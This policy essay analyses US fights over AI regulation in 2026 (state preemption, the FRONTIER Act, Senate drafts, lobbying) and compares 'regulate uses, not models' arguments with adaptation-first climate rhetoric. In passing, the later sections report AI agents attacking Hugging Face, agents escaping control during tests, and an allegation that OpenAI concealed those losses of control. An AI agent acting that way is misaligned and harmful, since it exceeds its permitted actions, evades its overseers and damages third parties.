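The bill's limits on states cover fewer subjects than the June draft's, but they have no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. They could still regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", as long as they did not put duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. Child protection laws, laws that apply to everyone and rules on a state government's own use of AI would also survive.

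The clause does not quite match the slogan, because it covers only disclosure, audits and incident reports. A state could argue that it was still free to impose a general duty of reasonable care, the core of SB 1047. SB 53's protections for whistleblowers also seem to fall outside the three subjects. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws that states had already passed.

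The clause also leaves a gap for smaller models. It defines a developer as almost any company that builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. Read literally, the clause would stop a state from making the developer of a small chemistry model report a safety incident, and the federal law would not require a report either. Newsom worried about dangerous models of this kind when he vetoed SB 1047.

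Trahan has since proposed changing the clause. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave those that protect people more in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

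A floor would end the division of labour that the June draft proposed, because states could again regulate development if their rules were stricter than Congress's. Companies would still face much of the variation between states that they want to avoid. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective, which may be difficult if, for example, it required faster incident reports but allowed weaker audits.

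### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators considered a bill closer to SB 1047. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters reporting on talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

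These details came mostly from unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist, and the negotiators had published no text. Still, two years after Newsom's veto, senior Republicans were discussing a duty of care for developers and a federal power to stop a release. The power to stop a release went further than SB 1047, which let courts intervene but gave no agency the power to approve or block models.

The table compares the federal proposals.

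| Proposal | Federal rules for developers | State rules on development | State rules on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Overridden | Limited |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety frameworks, audits every six months | Suspended for three years | Kept |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, annual audits, emergency orders | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Kept |
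| Trahan's revision, November | More reporting and audits than in July | Kept if stricter than federal law | Apparently kept |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block releases | Overridden | No text published |

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft's provisions for outside evaluations, incident reports and published safety plans. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk on roughly the scale used in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override some state laws on the subjects it covers.

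### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first, so Trahan will probably have to introduce her revision as a new bill. The June draft never became a bill, and the White House framework remains a set of recommendations.

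The Senate talks had stalled by late September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. By November he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

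Democrats will control that Congress, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump, who has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation, can veto what they pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so on these figures Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The new House will include Wiener, who won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco.

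*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a conference in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, thought a comprehensive federal law likely within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states, which is close to the division in the June draft. Yet he objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Until Congress acts, state laws remain the main rules on AI developers in the United States.

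### Advocates' records on rules for uses

Some opponents of developer rules have supported laws that regulate uses, as one would expect if they believe the law should do so. Ng praised the DEFIANCE Act in TIME. The bill, which the Senate had passed without objection in July 2024, would let victims of deepfakes sue the people who make or share the images. Before SB 1047 existed, IBM proposed rules for risky applications that would have put duties on IBM itself and its customers.

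The California Chamber of Commerce was less consistent. While campaigning against SB 1047 and asking for users to be held liable, it also opposed AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated tools for discrimination before using them in decisions such as hiring. AB 2930 was California's closest equivalent to Colorado's law. It failed at the end of August 2024, the same week the Assembly passed SB 1047.

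| Advocate | Rules on developers | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | Opposed SB 1047 | Supported the DEFIANCE Act |
| IBM | Opposed regulating the technology apart from its use, but accepted disclosure | Asked for impact assessments and bias tests |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047, but would accept a national disclosure rule | Relies mainly on existing law, with new rules to protect children |
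| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Opposed AB 2930 |
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 | Signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in 2024 |
| Trump administration | Opposed Utah's HB 286 | Sued over Colorado's law, but Trump signed the Take It Down Act |
| Elon Musk and xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | xAI sued over Colorado's law |

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, is a clear example of a rule on use. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. The administration's record fits the slogan less well when a use-based law puts duties on businesses in advance. In addition to the suit over Colorado's law, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July under which federal law would override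 a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

Someone can support regulating uses and oppose a particular rule on use without hypocrisy. Colorado's law, for example, might have been a poor way to prevent discrimination. Perault has always preferred enforcing existing law to requiring new paperwork, so he can consistently oppose such laws. An organisation that presents use-based rules as the alternative to SB 1047 has more to explain if it opposes them whenever they would bind its own members.

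Support for rules against deepfakes is also weak evidence that an advocate is serious about regulating uses, because these rules punish individuals who behave badly and require very little of most companies. That may be why the Senate could pass one without objection. Support for rules on hiring or lending is better evidence, since they require more of ordinary businesses. By this standard, IBM's record is stronger than Ng's, although Ng, unlike the Chamber, never had members who would have to comply with such rules.

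The technology trade group CCIA has asked mainly for uniform rules. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill in 2026. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December conference that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies needed a harmonised national approach. That position is consistent with supporting federal rules on developers, users or both.

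Musk did the opposite. He supported the best-known bill on developers, and his company then fought the best-known law on uses. Support for one kind of rule doesn't imply support for the other. A company may find it easier to test its model for catastrophic risks than to check every product that contains it for discrimination.

### Campaign money

Both sides have spent heavily on politics. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate spending with candidates. One of the network's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

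On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Days before Trahan and Obernolte released their June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose limits on state AI laws.

These are commitments and announced gifts, so they do not show how much each group spent on a given race or whether the money changed any votes. In one exit poll, summarised by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many may have been thinking of electricity bills and local construction rather than frontier models.

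### A study of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of it in news coverage of AI. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, from academic research, media reports and the work of advocacy groups. They then marked by hand every mechanism they found in 100 news articles. They used 25 of the articles to test the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, for the main count.

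Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most common category was influence over public debate and knowledge, including the way companies frame an issue. The second most common was evasion of existing law, such as disputed interpretations of copyright and privacy rules. These mechanisms most often appeared alongside arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

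All three arguments appeared in the campaign against SB 1047, so the study is relevant to how opponents made their case. But Birhane and colleagues emphasise that their work is descriptive and interpretive and does not measure how much capture occurs. The main sample comes from one news agency, so the count partly reflects what its editors considered newsworthy. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement of what qualifies as a mechanism, and many of the instances concern matters such as copyright that have little to do with whether to regulate models or uses.

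The study's counts also cannot show whether the arguments are true. A claim that a bill would slow innovation belongs under the same heading whether it is false or well supported. Checking the claim would require examining the bill and its likely effects.

Some of the study's background is also wrong. It lists gifts of $1 million each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple as contributions to Trump's campaign, but the money went to his inaugural fund, and the gift attributed to Apple came from its chief executive, Tim Cook. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates. The study also treats Leading the Future and Meta's separate effort as a single super PAC. These errors don't affect the count of 249.

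Birhane and colleagues give a European example that bears more directly on rules for models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, an AI developer that stood to benefit from the lighter rules for foundation models that France proposed in 2023. This is a good reason to ask how France reached its position, though Germany and Italy held the same one.

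### The charge against the large laboratories

Opponents of developer rules similarly accuse the large laboratories that support such rules of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Ng and LeCun both made this accusation in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

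The charge was most plausible in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that the government license the development of the most capable models. Licensing could have kept new companies out of the market, the danger Howard warned of two months later. The charge fits the later bills less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they could easily have afforded to comply.

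The recent proposals also put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Under the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, the rules would apply to developers of very large models only if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup below both thresholds would be exempt. The rules could still help Anthropic against competitors of its own size that do less testing, and the draft's limits on state laws and on the government's power to stop a model would help Anthropic directly. These benefits give legislators reason to read the draft carefully, but they are different from shutting out small rivals.

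### What motives can and cannot show

An argument does not become unsound because the person making it would profit if others accepted it. Ball argued against compute thresholds before he worked for OpenAI. If he repeated the argument today, his interest would be different, but o1-mini would still have outperformed larger models and his premises would be as strong or weak as before. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that SB 1047 covered cheap fine-tuning was mistaken, and it would have been equally mistaken if a charity had made it.

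CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. Because the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and CCIA's members would benefit from preemption, a legislator has good reason to want an independent estimate before relying on the figure.

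The same caution applies to developers that vouch for their own safety. Outsiders can read a published safety framework, but they cannot easily tell whether a company follows it or how a model behaved in an internal test. An auditor can check, if it does not depend too heavily on the company's goodwill. Fiefia told the December conference that Utah lawmakers were still working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Companies would also pay their auditors under the FRONTIER Act, but the government would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, require them to disclose their funding and revoke the licences of any that lost their independence.

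## The comparison with adaptation-first arguments on climate

Climate policy has its own dispute about whether governments should act on the source of a danger or on its effects. Mitigation means limiting climate change, mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Adaptation means coping with the consequences. Miami, for example, was spending an estimated $400 million to $500 million on raising flooded streets and similar work, according to an article in The Conversation. Most governments do some of each. The adaptation-first argument is that adaptation should take priority, because people can manage in a warmer world and deep cuts in emissions would cost too much or achieve too little.

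Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of the oil company ExxonMobil, argued along these lines at the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2012. He said humans had always adapted and would adapt to climate change too. If changing weather moved the areas where crops grow, that was "an engineering problem" with "engineering solutions". He rejected the fear that led people to say "we just have to stop this". ExxonMobil had officially favoured a carbon tax since 2009, so Tillerson did not oppose every climate policy, but he offered adaptation as a reason to be less alarmed about emissions.

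Adaptation works less well the more warming there is. A city can raise its streets by half a metre, but each further rise in sea level costs more to adapt to, and eventually some districts become impossible to defend. Cutting emissions therefore makes adaptation cheaper, much as rules on developers made defences more effective in one version of the earlier invented case. Adaptation also makes people who emitted very little, such as farmers in Bangladesh, pay much of the cost. Hospitals and volunteer software maintainers are in a similar position with AI.

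### When adaptation was taboo

For years many environmentalists avoided talking about adaptation because they thought it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that believing people can adapt to almost anything is "ultimately a kind of laziness", and he doubted that they would react in time. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner about lessons for AI safety, quotes this passage and adds that Gore had changed his mind by 2008. The essay argues that by then adaptation had been neglected relative to mitigation for decades, and had arrived late in many of the places that needed it most.

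Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz criticised this neglect in a 2007 *Nature* commentary, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. They pointed out that past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and that cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as rapid population growth on coasts. In the Philippines, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres or more, so emissions cuts alone would have left most of that flood risk in place.

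All of this is compatible with cutting emissions, and it carries over to AI fairly well. Nobody can recall the open-weight models people have already downloaded, just as nobody can undo past emissions, so hospitals need better defences whatever the law requires of future models. Their old equipment is also exposed to criminals who don't use AI. Supporters of rules on developers would repeat the climate movement's mistake if they treated every proposal for better defences as an excuse for inaction.

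### A classification of arguments for delay

The opposite worry is that people use reasonable-sounding arguments to put off action indefinitely. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) collects arguments that accept climate change as real but justify doing little about it. The co-authors drew up an initial list, then refined it using written testimony on climate bills in Massachusetts and media coverage from Germany, the UK, Norway and the United States. The final list has twelve arguments in four groups, and each group rests on answering "no" to a different question.

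| Group | Question | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our responsibility to act? | Individuals should change their habits; other countries or industries emit more; others would take advantage of our cuts |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are large changes necessary? | Technology will soon solve the problem; the fossil fuel industry is part of the solution; existing targets and progress are enough; policy should rely on voluntary measures |
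| Emphasise the downsides | Are emissions cuts worth the cost? | Cuts burden the poor; cuts threaten basic living standards; ambitious policies would lose public support |
| Surrender | Is it still possible to limit climate change? | Societies cannot change that much; it is already too late |

Adaptation-first is not one of the twelve forms of climate delay that Lamb and colleagues classify. They mention adaptation only under surrender, as what remains if someone has decided that emissions cuts are impossible or come too late. They quote a New Yorker opinion article which says that preparing for a climate apocalypse requires admitting that nobody can prevent it. Tillerson's argument does not fit there, because he was confident rather than resigned. It is closer to technological optimism, but the paper uses that term for the belief that technology will cut emissions. Calling adaptation-first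 a recognised form of climate delay therefore extends the classification.

The classification also does not show that the arguments are wrong. Lamb and colleagues write that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may use them in good faith. On their account, an argument causes delay when it misrepresents the facts, creates conflict or makes action seem impossible. They did not measure how often people use the twelve arguments or what effect the arguments have.

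Two replies in the same journal are relevant to the AI debate. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, objected that a statement's effect depends on who makes it and in what circumstances, so its wording alone may not show whether it promotes inaction. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, noted that supporters of climate action can also cause delay, for example by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. An AI campaigner who opposed SB 53 because it lacked SB 1047's duty of care would risk delaying regulation in the same way.

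### How ExxonMobil wrote about consumers

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, studied in detail one of the delay arguments, the claim that responsibility lies mainly with consumers. They compared 180 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers and 76 advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles). All the advertorials ran in the *New York Times* between 1972 and 2009 and took some position on climate change.

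Supran and Oreskes used software to find words that were unusually common in one set of documents, adjusting for the sets' different lengths. They also used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and then examined the advertorials' arguments by hand. The table gives some of their counts as uses per 10,000 words.

| Term | Advertorials | Internal documents | Peer-reviewed papers |
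|---|---|---|---|
| "demand" | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| "consumers" | 6.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "meet" or "to meet" | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| "fossil fuel" | 2.6 | 20.6 | 5.0 |

The advertorials tended to present emissions as a result of the public's demand for energy, which the company was merely helping to meet. One from 2007 advised readers to use electricity wisely and improve their cars' mileage. But a 1982 internal memo acknowledged a connection between "Exxon's major business" and rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the public texts treated climate change as a downstream problem of consumption, while the private and academic ones more often recognised the upstream role of fossil fuel supply.

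Genre probably explains part of the contrast, since advertisements are more likely than technical memos to mention consumers. The result for "fossil fuel" also depends on the exact term. The plural, "fossil fuels", was more than three times as common in the advertorials as in the papers, so the company did not avoid the subject. One advertorial described fossil fuels as necessary to meet society's needs. The study does not measure whether the advertorials changed anyone's mind. Supran and Oreskes accept that consumer demand is part of the problem, and their complaint is about how much the advertorials emphasized it.

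Chevron has made the same argument in court. California cities sued five oil companies over the costs of climate change, and in 2018 Chevron's lawyer told the court that energy use, not oil production, was driving emissions: "It's the way people are living their lives." The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to ignore the public's responsibility for using the fuel. In 2020 an appeals court vacated the dismissal because it found that the judge had wrongly treated the cities' claim as a federal one. Supran and Oreskes see a precedent in the tobacco industry, which defended smoking as a free choice in its advertising and then blamed smokers in court for making that choice.

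### Which patterns fit the AI debate

The three main approaches to AI correspond to different kinds of climate policy. Better defences correspond to adaptation. Rules on developers resemble limits on coal mines and oil wells, because both act upstream. Rules on use are closer to fuel-efficiency standards for cars, which are a form of mitigation. "Regulate uses, not models" is therefore an adaptation-first argument only when its supporters rely on defences instead of any limits, or wait for harm and then try to repair it.

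Some of the delay arguments have clear counterparts in AI. One is the title of a 2023 essay by a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which proposes using AI to defend against people who misuse it. The table matches several patterns of argument with quoted claims.

| Climate argument | Claim about AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility lies with consumers | Howard: "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" | Well for customers' misuse, poorly for accidents in a company's own tests |
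| Others would gain from our restraint | Chamber of Progress: "SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA" | Well |
| The industry is part of the solution | Andreessen: "AI Will Save the World" | Partly, since AI does find software flaws that defenders can fix |
| Policy should rely on voluntary measures | France, Germany and Italy: "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models | Partly, since they objected to binding rules on models rather than on uses |
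| Limits would cost too much | Ng: "a major blow" to open source | Partly, since the cost to open research could be real |
| Limits are impossible | International Center for Law & Economics: "You Can't Export Control the Future" | Partly, since the article recommends hardening systems, not giving up |

The comparison fits two common positions badly. Most opponents of AI rules think catastrophe is unlikely, and few believe it is already inevitable. Todd O'Boyle's remark about "science fiction fantasies" is closer to denying the danger than to delaying a response, and Lamb and colleagues treat denial as a separate category.

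Even the comparison with consumer responsibility is imperfect. In its advertorials, ExxonMobil asked law-abiding customers to change ordinary habits, whereas Perault wants to prosecute people who commit fraud. Every petrol car also emits carbon dioxide, however well its owner drives, so no rule against misuse could solve the problem. Most uses of an AI model harm nobody, so separating good uses from bad ones is more reasonable in AI policy than in climate policy.

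But an AI developer can also have more control than an oil company over how its product is used. A developer that hosts its own model can block a request or close an account, whereas an oil company cannot stop its petrol from being used in a getaway car. And when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no consumer's demand could explain what happened.

The parallel is also doubtful when it comes to the gap between what companies knew privately and what they said publicly. ExxonMobil's advertorials promoted doubt about climate science, and its own researchers' work did not support that doubt. Large AI laboratories, by contrast, have warned publicly about their technology so often that critics accuse them of exaggerating. A closer parallel is California's allegation, still untested in court, that OpenAI kept quiet about most of the times it lost control of agents.

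### Whether talk of adaptation weakens support for cuts

Gore's generation feared that people who heard about adaptation would care less about emissions, as a driver with full insurance might take less care. Psychologists call this risk compensation. In the opposite effect, risk salience, hearing about flood defences reminds people that floods are a serious danger and makes them more willing to support prevention.

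Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested whether learning about adaptation raises or lowers support for cutting emissions. In their first experiment, participants read one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which presented it as a way to use resources efficiently, reduce emissions, or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other groups, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions.

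Larger experiments have mostly had similar results. Urban and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, ran five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries and found no evidence that attention to one approach reduced support for the other. Two of the five gave weak evidence that thinking about adaptation first made people somewhat more favourable to mitigation.

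Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, gave 2,000 people an article about a higher petrol tax. Support for the tax rose modestly when the article mentioned the costs of coping with climate change, and more clearly when it put the increase in household electricity bills at $500 a year. This supports risk salience, but it does not directly test the fear about adaptation, because telling people that coping will be expensive is very different from telling them, as Tillerson did, that engineers can handle it.

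A study of Norwegian farmers comes closer to such a test and also looked at behaviour. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 vegetable and potato growers. Some watched a video presenting cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, as a way to adapt to climate change, others watched one presenting them as a way to limit it, and a control group saw no video. Compared with the control group, farmers who saw the adaptation video were more supportive of a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions, while the mitigation video had no significant effect. Neither video persuaded more farmers to plant cover crops, according to later applications for a government subsidy.

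*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two experiments in which US adults' preference between adaptation and mitigation depended on their party and on how the question presented adaptation. Some remedies may also be more likely than others to reduce support for emissions cuts. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air could do so. Carbon removal is meant to undo the cause of climate change, so it may make emissions seem less urgent in a way that a sea wall does not.

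These findings are mildly reassuring for people who want both rules and defences, but they concern climate change. A comparable experiment on AI would show some participants a report about patching software or screening DNA orders, then ask all participants about duties on developers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK, headlines about AI catastrophe did not make participants less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Attention to one AI problem apparently need not reduce attention to another, but the study did not compare defences with limits on developers.

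Adaptation can also displace mitigation without changing public opinion. A legislature has limited time and money, and lobbyists can offer a modest programme of defences as a substitute for a bill they dislike. An experiment in which people read a single article cannot detect this kind of displacement.

### Few developers, many emitters

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be more tractable than climate change because it involves a handful of frontier developers and perhaps one or two dozen important states, whereas billions of people cause emissions. This favours rules on developers, since a regulator can inspect five or ten companies more easily than it can change how billions of people travel and heat their homes.

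The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because it compares the makers of AI with the users of fossil fuels. Fossil fuels have far fewer producers than users. Richard Heede traced 63 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions from 1751 to 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Yet governments have usually regulated emissions where people burn the fuel, partly because countries that produce oil and coal resist limits on supply. Rules are easier to enforce when there are few companies to supervise, but they may still be hard to pass. This advantage will also shrink if cheaper training lets many more companies build dangerous models.

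### Emissions add up, but models can be copied

The objection that others will not join in is stronger for misuse of AI than for climate change. Suppose five countries each produce a fifth of the world's emissions. If one stops, the yearly total falls by a fifth, provided the others do not increase theirs. But if one of five developers with equally capable models keeps its model private while the rest publish their weights, criminals can download any of the other four, so the restriction achieves very little.

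Accidents inside AI companies follow the climate pattern instead. If one of the five developers keeps its agents from escaping during tests, it removes its own share of the danger, whatever its competitors do, so duties to contain and monitor agents are worth having even if foreign companies ignore them.

The two cases also differ in timing. Cutting emissions late is worse than cutting them early, but each tonne avoided still helps. Once a model's weights are public, restricting the developer does not affect the copies others hold, so limits on release are useful mainly before a new capability is first released. This favours early action by the leading developers. It also supports the adaptation case for preparing defences, because a single leak could undo years of successful restriction.

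### Scientific agreement and the benefits at stake

Climate scientists spent decades building a consensus that people are warming the planet, and they can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can calculate how much risk another 10^26 operations of training would add. Opponents of AI rules can reasonably cite this uncertainty against expensive or permanent restrictions. The uncertainty is a much weaker argument against requirements to test models and report incidents, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

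The essay's author also observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas many people expect AI to bring benefits on that scale. This makes restraint on AI harder to defend, though the author understates the benefits of fossil fuels. They powered industrialisation, and some opponents of rapid emissions cuts still argue that abandoning them would slow the growth that reduces poverty. Defenders of emissions cuts can now point to solar and wind power as substitutes with many of the same benefits.

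AI has no exact equivalent, but most of the rules legislators have passed do not require one. A company that publishes a safety framework and reports accidents can still sell its model to cancer researchers. The benefits of AI are a strong argument against a ban on training or a long delay, but only a weak one against SB 53. The conflict is sharper for open-weight models, because keeping the weights private would also prevent outside researchers from examining or modifying them.

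### When there is too little time to adapt

Gore's worry about reacting in time is more serious for AI than it was for the climate. A city has decades to plan for rising seas, although heatwaves and storms can arrive with little warning. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, and a hospital may need longer than that to replace vulnerable equipment.

Unlike a rising sea, attackers also respond to defences. A criminal who finds one hospital well protected can try another or change methods. Protection that works this year may therefore fail next year, and defenders have to keep paying for it.

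Speed is a problem for legislators too. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and the day SB 53 took effect. A law that names particular models or dangers could be out of date before it applies, which is one reason to prefer lasting duties such as incident reporting and secure testing. The shortage of time counts against both relying on defences alone and writing rules that need a new vote for every new kind of model.

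Some harms are too large for people to adapt to, however much warning they have. Coastal towns can move inland, but nothing can bring back the victims of a pandemic. If AI could make a pandemic substantially more likely, policy has to rely mainly on prevention, and some of that prevention has to apply to models as well as their uses. An adaptation-first approach is much easier to defend for ordinary fraud, because banks can refund customers and improve their checks.

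### Shared arguments and motives

Tillerson's case for adaptation and some arguments against AI rules share a structure. Both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an activity can cause harm, and then leave most of the response to people downstream of the companies that profit from it. The comparison is therefore a reason to check whether those people have the time, money and knowledge to cope, and whether acting at the source would make their task easier. It does not settle the answer, which may differ between fraud and biological weapons.

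The similar structure of the two arguments is not evidence that the people making them have the same motive. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting access, but they also support transparency rules that many companies have opposed. Ball rejects compute thresholds and proposes other duties for the largest developers. Treating either position as oil-industry rhetoric would ignore most of what they recommend. Lobbying records, which vary widely among opponents of AI rules, are better evidence of motive than a resemblance between arguments.

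The campaigner's essay *Notes from the other existential risk* draws the parallel mainly to warn AI safety advocates. It quotes Bernardi and colleagues' proposal for societal adaptation to AI with approval and calls the choice between absorbing shocks and preventing them a false one. On this reading, the climate movement was wrong to suspect everyone who talked about adaptation, and the same suspicion would be a mistake in AI.

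Lamb and colleagues hope to make the public more resistant to delay arguments by warning about them in advance. That may be sensible for claims that evidence has already refuted, but it would have been a poor way to treat Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, which later models partly confirmed. If supporters of SB 1047 had dismissed her argument as a delaying tactic, they would have missed a weakness in the bill.

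Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's advertisements with what its own staff had written, which gave them a better basis for their charge against the company than similar wording would have. A comparable case against an AI company would need the same kind of evidence. California's suit against OpenAI may make some internal documents public, but they would probably concern the company's testing rather than why a16z or the California Chamber of Commerce opposed rules on developers.
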